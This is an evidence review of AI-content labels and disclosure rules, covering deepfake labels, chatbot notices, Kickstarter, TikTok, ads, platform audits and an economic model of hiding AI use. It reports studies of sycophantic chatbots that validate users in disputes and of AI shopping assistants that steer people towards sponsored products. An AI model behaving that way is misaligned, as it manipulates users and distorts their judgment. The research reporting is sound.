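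The spillover from labelling fakes also does some good when it makes people a little more confident in unlabelled photographs that are authentic. In feeds where most unlabelled pictures are genuine, that benefit could outweigh the extra trust in the fakes that slip through. Recital 133's concern about damage to trust in information generally is about these genuine pictures.

The effect also doesn't appear everywhere. Wittenberg and her co-authors raise implied authenticity as a risk but cite Altay and Gilardi's headline experiments as possible evidence against it. People may also be too suspicious of images for a missing label to reassure them. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Participants remembered poorly where the picture had come from, and many thought even the real photograph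 was synthetic. Those who thought their picture was synthetic had a lower opinion of the outlet, whether or not they were right, and labels did little to correct participants' mistakes.

### Chatbots that flatter

Most people will see the chatbot notice in Article 50(1) more often than a deepfake label, and the European Commission hopes it will help them rely on chatbots less blindly. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar notice in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong. Earlier experiments had found that people who discuss a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot become less willing to make up with the other person.

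The researchers recruited 2,610 people who had been in a real dispute, for example because they had left someone out or interfered in someone else's business. Each person discussed the dispute over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first said that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second said that it was AI and might validate users even when they were wrong. The third added that such validation harms people's relationships and well-being.

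Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they had been in the right in the dispute and whether they ought to apologise or otherwise make amends. The table shows some of the differences from the group without a banner, in standard deviations. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief that they were right | Intention to make amends |
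| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is AI | Less than 0.08 either way | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| It is AI and may flatter you | −0.18* | −0.15* | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, and this does harm | −0.16* | −0.11* | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The plain notice changed none of the perceptions the researchers measured, which also included how objective the chatbot seemed and how good its answers were. One likely reason is that few people who sign up for an online study and chat with a tireless, agreeable partner will think it is human. The notice could matter more on a dating site or a phone line, where people do mistake AI for a human.

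After the stronger warnings, people trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to return to it, but they remained about as convinced that they had been right in the quarrel. Ibrahim and her co-authors had decided beforehand that an effect smaller than 0.15 standard deviations would matter little. The data for the two stronger warnings are compatible with a reduction in self-righteousness of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so a small benefit remains possible, but nothing in the results suggests a large one.

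Gallegos and her co-authors similarly found that people changed their minds after reading policy messages they knew AI had written. A label gives people a reason to discount the source, but they may already have absorbed the argument or enjoyed the sympathy. Ibrahim's team point to earlier research on human flatterers, who influence even people who know the flattery is insincere. Flattery also concerns the user's view of herself, which is harder to check than a claim about the news. The team conclude that developers should change how the models behave instead of relying on warnings.

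### Better judgment or more doubt

A 2026 meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, pooled 60 effects from 24 publications on AI-made misinformation, with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, labels modestly reduced the credibility of content on average, but the results varied so much with medium, design and context that nobody should treat labels alone as a reliable remedy. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, two of the panel's scientists, Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), say that a badly designed label can do nothing or even backfire. They would keep labelling, but they call it a design problem that needs rigorous testing.

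The panel found more consistent results for what it calls preventive corrective information, which people receive before they see anything false. This might be a short explanation of how AI systems produce text, a reminder that they make mistakes, or a prompt to think about accuracy. It reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. Valenzuela and Herasimenka also report that people have become harder to fool with synthetic images over the years, while false AI-written text has become more convincing. This is a problem for Article 50, whose visible labels cover deepfakes more fully than text.

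But true content may lose credibility too. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos explaining how ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, can produce political disinformation or art. Viewers then called more news items false but were no better at telling false news from true.

Current evidence suggests that AI labels mainly lower belief in the content they are attached to. None of the experiments that mixed true and false claims found that labels made people better at telling them apart. In the experiments with headlines, labels lowered belief in true and false items by about the same amount. In the American and European experiment with images, they probably lowered belief in true claims slightly more, and in China they raised belief in false ones. Most of the effects are small, so both the harm and the benefit are limited. Lowering belief equally in true and false content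 prevents errors only where most of the labelled content is false, as in the earlier worked example.

Labels work better for the more modest task of showing people that a picture isn't a record of a real event. The German participants rightly became more sceptical of labelled synthetic images. Labels help most when the picture itself is deceptive, as in a clip of a politician giving a speech that never took place. They are least useful when the picture is artificial but the message is accurate, as when a chief executive's avatar reads out the correct profit figures.

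## What labels do to clicks, pledges, sales and subscriptions

Most participants in the experiments described so far gave ratings or said what they would do. Several teams have instead measured how backers, viewers and customers on commercial platforms spend their money or time when AI use is disclosed. After a crowdfunding site made disclosure compulsory, AI projects raised about 40% less, while a label on a news picture made almost no difference to newsletter sign-ups. Some of that gap comes from the methods, because when a platform changes its rules for everybody on the same day, researchers have no randomly chosen comparison group and have to construct one.

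### Pledges on Kickstarter

On Kickstarter, people pledge money to projects such as games, films and gadgets, usually in return for the finished product. Since 29 August 2023, creators have had to say whether and how they used AI, and their answer appears in a "Use of AI" section on the project's page. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the change.

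Difference-in-differences uses the change in pledges to other projects to estimate what would have happened to AI projects without the policy. It compares pledges both over time and between the two kinds of project because pledges might have fallen across the whole site, and the two kinds may always have raised different amounts. The table uses invented dollar amounts, chosen to match Wang and Liang's main result.

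| | Before the policy | After the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other projects | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| AI projects, if they had followed the same trend | $6,000 | $4,800 |
| AI projects, actual | $6,000 | $2,890 |

Other projects raised 20% less after the policy, so AI projects should also have dropped by 20%, to $4,800. They raised $2,890, and Wang and Liang attribute this 39.8% shortfall to disclosure. They also estimate that AI projects had 23.9% fewer backers and were 5.7 percentage points less likely to reach their funding goal. Kickstarter creators receive nothing if they miss their goal.

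The 39.8% figure applies to a typical project rather than to the site's total takings. Wang and Liang analyse the logarithm of the money raised, so a drop from $200 to $100 counts as much as one from $2 million to $1 million. Small projects therefore strongly influence the estimate.

#### Which projects counted as AI projects

Creators did not have to disclose AI use before August 2023, so Wang and Liang looked for earlier AI projects by searching titles and descriptions for 132 terms. These included technical phrases such as "neural network", expressions creators used themselves, and the names of models such as ChatGPT. About 15% of projects contained at least one term. The search found 1,185 (97%) of the 1,220 projects that disclosed AI use after the policy took effect.

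It also found many AI projects that disclosed nothing. If AI projects were as common after the policy as over the whole two years, roughly 3,000 of the 20,514 later projects were AI projects, and only about four in ten of those carried a disclosure. But a gadget that runs on machine learning could match the list even if no AI had helped to design it.

The search counted a project from before the policy as an AI project only if its page mentioned AI, so creators who used an image generator without saying so went into the comparison group. The 39.8% is therefore closer to the effect of moving from a mention somewhere in the pitch to a separate section that spells out what AI did. It doesn't measure the effect of disclosing AI use that was previously hidden.

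Wang and Liang therefore ran a second analysis on the projects that did disclose. They paired each with a similar project from before the policy, and did the same for projects that disclosed nothing. In this sample of 4,880, disclosing projects raised about 63% less and had about 47% fewer backers. One would expect a larger effect once the AI group excludes non-disclosing projects. But the earlier project in a pair may not have used AI, in which case the figure includes backers' reactions to both the AI work and the disclosure.

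#### What else could explain the drop

Difference-in-differences works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. Wang and Liang checked the twelve months beforehand and found no significant change in the gap between AI projects and the rest, so a slow decline in AI projects is an unlikely explanation. This check can't rule out something that hit AI projects around the time of the policy or afterwards, such as a wave of hastily made ones or growing anger about AI art.

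The policy may also have changed who used AI on Kickstarter. Creators with good reputations might have dropped their AI artwork or launched elsewhere rather than fill in the form, leaving weaker projects in the AI group. Kickstarter can also suspend projects that fail to disclose, and its reviewers can ask for more evidence. Any losses from these effects would be due to the policy, but not to backers losing trust after reading a label. The evidence that the policy hurt AI projects is fairly strong, but it is much less certain how much of the loss came from the label itself.

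#### Detail, sincerity and hype

Creators disclosed their use of AI in very different ways. Wang and Liang had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score each disclosure for how central AI was to the project, how specific the explanation was, and how personal and honest it sounded. They measured enthusiasm with a separate program that looks for positive and negative words. When all four features were analyzed together, projects in which AI did most of the work raised about 55% less than projects in which it had a supporting role. Creators who gave more detail than most raised about twice as much as those who gave less, and those who sounded sincere had a similar advantage. Projects with the most enthusiastic disclosures raised about 40% less.

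People who write a careful disclosure probably also run a better project, so Wang and Liang tested each feature of the disclosures in an experiment. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real Kickstarter disclosures to be, for example, vague instead of specific. Then 318 Americans, about 40 for each version, rated their willingness to pledge on a seven-point scale.

| Feature of the disclosure | Willingness to pledge when high | When low |
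| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of the work | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Detail | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Sincerity | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Enthusiasm | 3.2 | 4.6 |

These averages leave out 52 people who didn't perceive the version they saw as intended, though Wang and Liang got similar results with them included. Enthusiastic wording made participants suspect "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about what the AI contributes, and those who suspected it also thought the creator less competent. Every participant saw some disclosure, so the experiments can't show whether the best one would do as well as none.

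### Likes and views

Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared responses to TikTok posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the analysis covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts received 7 to 8% fewer likes when viewers knew that AI had made them. This loss was far smaller than on Kickstarter, perhaps partly because liking a post is free, while pledging commits money to a stranger's promise.

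The researchers also ran eight preregistered experiments to find out why. In the published version, Carney et al. reject several obvious explanations, including doubts about the post's quality and a general dislike of AI. They found that disclosure weakens viewers' parasocial connection, the one-sided bond people form with a creator who doesn't know them. Participants thought creators who disclosed AI use had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them, according to Science Says. The effect disappeared when the disclosure named Photoshop's neural filters, a tool that sounded difficult to use. This is useful evidence because the researchers varied apparent effort directly instead of only asking people about it.

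Studies that ask people how they would react find larger losses. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, showed 325 and then 371 people Instagram posts labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports that for emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower with the "AI-generated" label and 24 points lower with "AI-enhanced". For informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points. These figures probably overstate the effect of an AI label on a real feed, because the comparison was with posts labelled as human-created.

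Some researchers have found no significant effect on engagement. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* mentions a 2025 experiment with 911 people in which labels helped participants recognise AI content but did not significantly change how likely they were to like, comment or share. Wittenberg and colleagues got the same result with the plain AI banner on misleading posts. If Carney and his co-authors are right about the weakened bond, the results are easier to reconcile, since viewers have no bond to lose with a stranger who posts a dubious picture of a politician.

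#### When labelled videos do better

Li, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement*, studied another large video platform that introduced a disclosure policy. They used difference-in-differences to compare video categories where AI was common with those where it was rare. Plays and likes for AI videos generally fell after the policy, as on TikTok. But labelled AI videos got more engagement than unlabelled ones, whether the creator or the platform added the label. Li and colleagues suggest that explicit disclosure eases viewers' distrust.

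Labels might help AI videos get more likes, but labelled videos could also come out ahead if labels put viewers off. Suppose there are 100 AI videos by skilled creators, which would get 1,000 likes each without a label, and 100 by careless creators, which would get 300. Skilled creators label 80 of theirs, careless ones label 20, and each label reduces a video's likes by 10%. The labelled videos then average 774 likes and the unlabelled ones 440, a 76% difference, even though each labelled video would have got more likes without its label.

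Selection could also explain why videos labelled by the platform had an advantage. If moderators are more likely to examine widely watched videos, popularity leads to labels. Li and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say they still have to deal with problems of this kind. Selection could affect the TikTok comparison too, which makes Carney's experiments especially important there.

Researchers could avoid the problem by randomly assigning labels on a live site. Deng and Qian (2026), in *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, registered such a trial on Zhihu, a Chinese knowledge-sharing platform. They planned to post AI-written answers from matching accounts with no label, a plain "AI-generated" label, or a label that also mentions manual revision or references.

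Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure increased engagement but lowered perceived quality. People may watch or comment on an AI clip out of curiosity, even if they think less of it.

### Advertisements and car sales

Patil and Rice (2026) ran eight studies, partly with data from Meta. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, disclosing AI use lowered the click-through rate, the share of viewers who click on an ad, by 2.23 percentage points. That would be a fifth of the clicks if about 11% of viewers normally clicked, and nearly half if 5% did. People thought the ads were low-effort and inferred that the products were poor too. The loss was greater for handmade goods and smaller for ads that stressed the efficiency of machines. People who buy handmade pottery are paying partly for somebody's labour, so an AI-made ad undermines the pitch in a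 way that it wouldn't for a parcel service.

*Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* (2025), a short news summary, describes research at New York University and Emory University. Ads made entirely by AI got 19% more clicks than human-made ones, while disclosing AI use cut clicks by 31.5%. If both figures apply to the same ads, a disclosed AI ad would get about 18% fewer clicks than a human-made one (1.19 × 0.685 ≈ 0.82). Disclosure would then more than cancel the AI ads' advantage, much as labels did for ChatGPT's headlines in Altay and Gilardi's experiment.

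MediaScience, a research firm, by contrast, tested four ways of labelling video ads and found that none reduced any measure of performance, according to TV Technology's *AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. The firm limits its conclusion to well-made ads. Viewers of a polished commercial may see signs of effort that a small banner ad on a social feed doesn't have.

A much larger randomised experiment suggests that sales can fall without a loss of trust. For *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues worked with an Asian car-sales website from November 2024 to August 2025 and randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven groups of about 22,000. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. The others saw a summary of either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, with different labels for its source.

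| Review summary | Label | Asked for a dealer appointment | Cars bought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 2.49% | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 2.41% | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 2.70% | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

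When a balanced summary carried an AI label, more people asked to see a dealer, but only 38 bought a car, compared with 70 who saw the same summary without the label. Choi and colleagues think that people assume an AI has worked systematically through all the reviews, and so believe both the praise and the complaints more. On this account, the praise leads them to the dealer, but the complaints weigh more heavily when they are about to spend some $62,000. Consistent with this, the label's effect was stronger for cars with more reviews.

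Choi and colleagues infer this explanation from what customers did, and the purchases are few, so it isn't settled. They also say that the AI label increased purchases when the summary listed only strengths, but 87 sales against 85 is hardly an increase. If their explanation is right, the website lost sales because the label made a warning more convincing. They call this a backfire, and it was one for the seller, but a customer who learned in time that a car was too big to park in the city may have been better off.

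### Chatbots that sell

The best-known figure on disclosure and sales predates ChatGPT. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%.

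The calls followed a tight script, so customers heard much the same pitch, but they found the disclosed bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, explains that some customers never learned they were talking to a bot and others learned at different points. Late disclosure reduced the loss of sales, as did a customer's earlier experience with AI. Companies in the EU can no longer disclose late, because people must know by the start of the interaction.

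Results for voice calls have varied since then. Wang and Liang cite a study in logistics in which people were less likely to respond to a voice chatbot that disclosed its identity, and another in which people trusted cloned voices more and continued to do so after disclosure.

Most people in a text chat already know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 98% of people who saw no AI label still knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of them wrongly remembered seeing a label. The 2019 result is therefore a poor guide to how a notice will affect customers in a shopping site's chat in 2026. It may still be a fair guide for phone agents that sound convincingly human.

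A notice can also leave out what the customer most needs to know. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI shopping assistants steered people towards sponsored products, in some cases with an explicit disclosure. Participants could keep the product they had chosen or take a dollar instead. After the researchers fully explained the manipulation, the share who kept the product fell by 5 percentage points in the group that had seen the disclosure, almost the same drop as in the groups that hadn't. The drop should have been smaller if the disclosure had prepared them.

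### Newsletter sign-ups

Readers can leave a news publisher without rating it badly, so Adena and colleagues ended their experiment with real and AI-made news pictures by offering the 2,870 British participants a free weekly newsletter. The pictures accompanied an article about the protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The agency photograph and the AI image each appeared with and without a line naming their source. Participants knew beforehand that they would be able to subscribe. Sign-ups were the main measure of demand, and the researchers asked whether the picture was AI-generated only after the offer.

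| Picture | Wanted the newsletter | Said the picture was AI-generated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph, no credit | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image, AI label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Labelling the AI image left sign-ups almost unchanged, at 37.2% against 37.0%. None of the differences in the newsletter column is statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to rule out average effects above roughly 5.5 to 7.8 percentage points, but a loss of two or three points, which would matter to a publisher, could have gone undetected.

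The other column shows why the label did so little. Just over half of the people who saw an image with "AI-generated" written under it said it was AI-generated, although participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. About 47% said the same of a real photograph with no credit. They had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing.

#### Why belief and demand went together

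People who thought their picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs drive behaviour, but they randomly assigned the pictures and not the beliefs. Someone who already distrusts the media may be quicker both to call a photograph fake and to refuse a newsletter, as might a reader bored by the article. Participants also chose whether to get the newsletter before answering the question about the picture, so some who declined may have called the picture AI-generated to justify their choice.

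The same problem affects a more striking claim in the paper, that AI images raised demand by about 10 points among people who misjudged where their picture came from and lowered it by about as much among those who judged correctly. People who misjudged the photograph thought it was AI, while people who misjudged the AI image thought it was real, so comparing them mostly compares suspicious readers with unsuspicious ones. Readers with the same belief about their picture wanted the newsletter about equally often whichever picture they had seen.

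Adena and colleagues tried a sounder method, instrumental variables, which uses only the differences in belief that random assignment caused. The AI label made people more likely to call the synthetic image AI, and the agency credit made them less likely to call the photograph AI, a combined shift of about 10 points. Using that shift, the researchers estimate that believing an image is AI lowers a reader's opinion of the outlet. Their estimate for newsletter demand is also negative but too imprecise to rely on.

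This method assumes that the captions affect readers only by changing what they believe about the picture. But an agency credit might also make a site look more professional, and an AI label might cast doubt on the text. One participant took the caption to mean that the whole article was AI-generated. So the experiment is only tentative evidence of a causal effect on the outlet's reputation, and the effect on subscriptions remains uncertain.

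### Suspicion where there is no label

In most disclosure experiments, the unlabelled version represents what happens without disclosure, but outside the laboratory, readers may suspect AI use on their own. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for such suspicions in 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 bestselling books on Amazon. A language model scored how strongly each reviewer suspected that AI had written the book, and was instructed not to count books that were merely about AI. A second model's scores agreed almost perfectly with the first's.

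Overall, 4.4% of the critical reviews voiced the suspicion. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI, though that is only 13 of 37 reviews. Gardening came second at 5.7%, partly because reviewers noticed AI-made pictures or couldn't find any trace of the author. Readers of books about AI may have the subject on their minds or may recognise a chatbot's formatting, and those books may also contain more AI text. Dibia can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows how the books were written.

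Critical reviews that voiced suspicion that a book was AI-generated contained more complaints about thin content (d = 0.90) and poor presentation (d = 0.78) than other critical reviews. Some reviewers used "AI-generated" loosely to mean generic or shallow. For a few self-published books, several reviewers independently pointed to concrete signs, such as leftover ChatGPT responses. A dull book written without AI could draw the loose accusation, and labels on other people's AI books wouldn't disprove it.

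Star ratings can hide readers' suspicions of AI writing from a buyer. The book that drew the most accusations still had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews said AI had written it. Suspicion doesn't necessarily stop sales either. Dibia cites work by Chakrabarty and colleagues on 14,419 self-published novels, in which books with substantial amounts of detected AI text sold on a commercial scale and took top positions from books without any, all without disclosing the AI text.

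## Whether labels are applied, and the incentive to hide AI use

In experiments, researchers decide which items carry a label, but on social media a label appears only if the poster discloses using AI or the platform's software detects it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found that about a third had no specific policy on AI content. By August 2026, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube all applied some labels automatically and let users add their own, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). Much of the AI content on these platforms is still unlabeled.

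### How often platforms label AI content

Some auditors collect public posts, decide which ones AI made and count the labels. For the TU Delft master's thesis *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) gathered more than 12,000 TikTok and YouTube Shorts videos with AI-related hashtags and checked a sample against each platform's own guidelines. Many TikTok videos that should have had a label didn't. YouTube used labels more often, but frequently on videos that didn't meet its criteria, and it usually put them in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms, looked at the top results for ordinary searches. In Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, fact-checkers reviewed posts in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia and picked out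 misinformation containing AI-made images or video.

Other auditors make AI images and videos, upload them and check whether they get labeled. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, did this twice, for *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* and *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. Rijsbosch and colleagues used both methods.

| Audit | Date | What the auditors checked | Share with a label |
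| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kuipers | Early 2025 | Videos with AI hashtags | YouTube Shorts 52%, TikTok 38% |
| AI Forensics | June 2025 | AI imagery in search results | TikTok about half, Instagram 3 of 13 posts |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 516 test posts on five platforms | 33% |
| Science Feedback | October 2025 | AI-made misinformation on six platforms | 16.5% |
| Indicator | March 2026 | More than 200 test images and videos | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
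| Rijsbosch and colleagues | August 2026 | Deepfakes on sensitive subjects | 33% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues | September 2026 | 59 test uploads to four platforms | 61% |

These figures don't form a clear trend, because the auditors sampled different things. Upload tests also overstate how often platforms label AI content, since the auditors don't try to disguise their files. Still, platforms are getting better at recognising unaltered AI files. Every platform in Indicator's tests except Instagram improved between October and March, and Instagram then labelled 14 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded in September. The lowest rate in the table, apart from Instagram's 14% in March 2026, is for misinformation, where a label would be most useful.

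### The EU since August 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues collected posts at the end of August 2026, a few weeks after Article 50 began to apply. They found 10,722 by searching the four platforms for 15 words connected with public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five words about AI, such as "madewithai". Three of the researchers then used the European Commission's Guidelines to decide which of a random 500 were deepfakes.

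The sample contained 75 deepfakes, of which 43 came from the searches about public risks. Only 14 of those 43 had a platform label. With so few posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. Deepfakes found through the AI keywords had labels much more often, so labels were most common where the caption already revealed the use of AI. The deepfakes had a median of about 160,000 views.

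Most of the missing labels could be legal, because Article 50 doesn't oblige private individuals or platforms to add them, and some of the posts dated from before August. That would be a problem with the reach of the rules rather than with compliance. The result therefore isn't a measure of how many people break the law, and the researchers don't present it as one.

The researchers probably also missed the most convincing fakes, because they counted a post as AI-made only if they could see clear signs. The platform had labelled five posts as AI-made that the researchers had marked as unclear or genuine. Either the platform had information the researchers lacked, or the labels were wrong.

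### Compliance in China

China's rules cover private posters and platforms too. *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says that in the first four months the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, and social media platforms added prominent notices to more than 220 million. Calculating a compliance rate would also require knowing how much AI content went unlabelled.

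The authorities do enforce the rules. In a campaign reported in February 2026, they penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). In April they sent inquiries, warnings and orders to correct violations to the companies behind CapCut, Maoxiang and Dreamina AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). A larger campaign had removed 5.61 million items by September, but it also targeted impersonation, vulgar material and harm to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), so that total is a poor measure of label enforcement.

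A market for removing labels has grown alongside the rules. Xinhua's reporters found basic tools for 9.9 yuan (about $1.40) and custom services costing thousands. As well as cropping the picture, sellers now strip the metadata, convert the file several times and repost it across platforms, some of which are worse at detecting AI than others.

Xinhua also mentions research at Xi'an Jiaotong University in which users' scepticism towards unfamiliar content rose by nearly 40% after the rules took effect, but it gives no details of the method. Even if the figure is right, greater scepticism doesn't necessarily make people better at spotting fakes.

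### Labels on human work

Platforms also put AI labels on work that people made themselves. In May 2024 Meta began adding "Made with AI" to Facebook, Instagram and Threads posts whose files contained standard signals of AI use. Photographers, including the former White House photographer Pete Souza, complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor editing. In July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into the post's menu for pictures that had only been edited with AI.

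In these cases, the software had often read the file correctly, because the photographer had used an editing tool that left an AI signal. The problem was the label's wording, which described the photograph as made by AI, so a better detector wouldn't have helped.

Detectors that guess from the look or style of content can flag work that involved no AI. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that TikTok, Instagram, YouTube and Substack have wrongly flagged creators who pride themselves on avoiding AI, and who feel the badge is like a "scarlet letter". OECD's *AI Content Detection Systems Mislabel Human Work* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, describes Chinese systems that classified human-written papers and genuine personal videos as AI-generated, which led to academic penalties and refusals of digital services.

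Even a fairly accurate detector produces many false labels when most content is human-made. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 posts are AI-made, and a detector correctly flags 80 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900. Then 45 of its 125 labels are false, or more than a third.

Platforms have begun to treat labels based on detection differently from labels based on more reliable signals. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove the labels this system applies, but not labels based on more reliable signals. China's rules use the word "suspected" when a platform has only detected traces of generation. Zhang Jiyu, a law scholar at Renmin University, told the Chinese news site Huanqiu that people whose content gets this label should have an easy way to object and shouldn't face serious punishment. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026), an analysis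 of the EU rules, also argues that people must be able to contest labels. The drawback is that people who did use AI can object too.

### When hiding pays

A creator who expects a label to cost views has a reason to keep quiet. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, turn this into an economic model. A creator with an AI-made work chooses whether to disclose, and the result depends on five quantities:

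- *v* is what the work is worth if viewers don't know about the AI.
- *f* is the fraction of that value left when the work carries an AI label.
- *β* is the chance that the platform detects hidden AI use.
- *k* is the fraction left after a further loss of trust, because the creator hid it.
- *p* is any penalty the platform imposes, such as reduced reach or lost advertising income.

A creator who discloses AI use gets *fv*. One who hides it gets *v* if the platform misses it and *fkv* − *p* if the platform catches it. The average payoff from hiding is therefore *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*. The cost of making the work and the platform's percentage commission are the same either way, so neither affects the choice.

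Suppose an AI-made video would earn its creator $1,000 without a label, and viewers discount labelled work by 30%. If she discloses the AI use, she earns $700. If she hides it and isn't caught, she earns $1,000. If the platform catches her, viewers apply the 30% discount and then take off another 20% for the concealment (*k* = 0.8, the value Wu and colleagues use in their illustrations), which leaves $560. With a detection rate of 60% and no other penalty, hiding earns 0.6 × $560 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $736 on average, $36 more than disclosing. At a detection rate of 70%, hiding earns $692 on average, so she does better to disclose.

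The table repeats the calculation for creators whose viewers mind AI less or more.

| | Viewers discount AI work by 10% | By 30% | By 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclose | $900 | $700 | $500 |
| Hide, one in three caught | $907 | $853 | $800 |
| Hide, 60% caught | $832 | $736 | $640 |
| Hide, 70% caught | $804 | $692 | $580 |
| Hide, 90% caught | $748 | $604 | $460 |
| Detection rate at which disclosing starts to pay | 36% | 68% | 83% |

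Setting the two payoffs equal with no penalty gives the last row, *β* = (1 − *f*) / (1 − *fk*). When the platform catches a third of those who hide their AI use, all three creators hide it. At a 60% detection rate only the first discloses, at 70% the first two do, and at 90% all three do.

The incentive to hide AI use is strongest for creators whose viewers dislike AI most, so the viewers who most want to know about it are often the least likely to find out. Some of those creators will avoid AI instead of hiding it. If making the video by hand costs an extra $300, handmade work is worth $700 on the table's scale. At a detection rate of 60%, the creator with the most hostile audience then makes the video herself, the one whose audience is in the middle hides her AI use, and the one with the most tolerant audience discloses it. Wu and colleagues find the same three groups in the general version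 of the model.

Losses measured on real platforms give a rough idea of how many creators who hide AI use a platform would have to catch before disclosing paid better than hiding. TikTok posts got 7 to 8% fewer likes when viewers knew about the AI. If income fell by the same proportion, the platform would have to catch about 30%. On Kickstarter, where AI projects raised about 40% less after disclosure became compulsory, it would have to catch 77%. Both estimates assume that creators who are caught lose a further 20% of their remaining income. The experiments on exposure suggest there is an extra loss, but they don't establish its size in money.

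#### Penalties and the platform's own interests

Large penalties can make up for weak detection. For the creator whose viewers discount AI work by 30%, a $60 penalty is enough to make disclosure pay at a detection rate of 60%. If the detection rate is one in three, the penalty has to be $460, nearly half of what the video could earn. Platforms can also penalize creators by cutting a post's audience. *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* (Dou, 2026) reports that the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu decided to restrict unlabelled AI posts after realistic videos impersonating public figures caused an outcry.

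Platforms may not want to punish concealment, however. In Wu and colleagues' model, the platform earns a commission on engagement, and both labels and the exposure of hidden AI use reduce engagement. The platform profits from requiring disclosure only when AI work is moderately good and moderately cheap to make. When AI work is good enough, the platform does best by not penalizing concealment. A legal duty might therefore be necessary where a platform prefers not to punish concealment.

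In the model, disclosure rules always reduce both unlabelled AI content and creators' total income. They raise average quality if AI work is worse than human work and tend to lower it if AI work is better, because some creators who would have used AI go back to working by hand.

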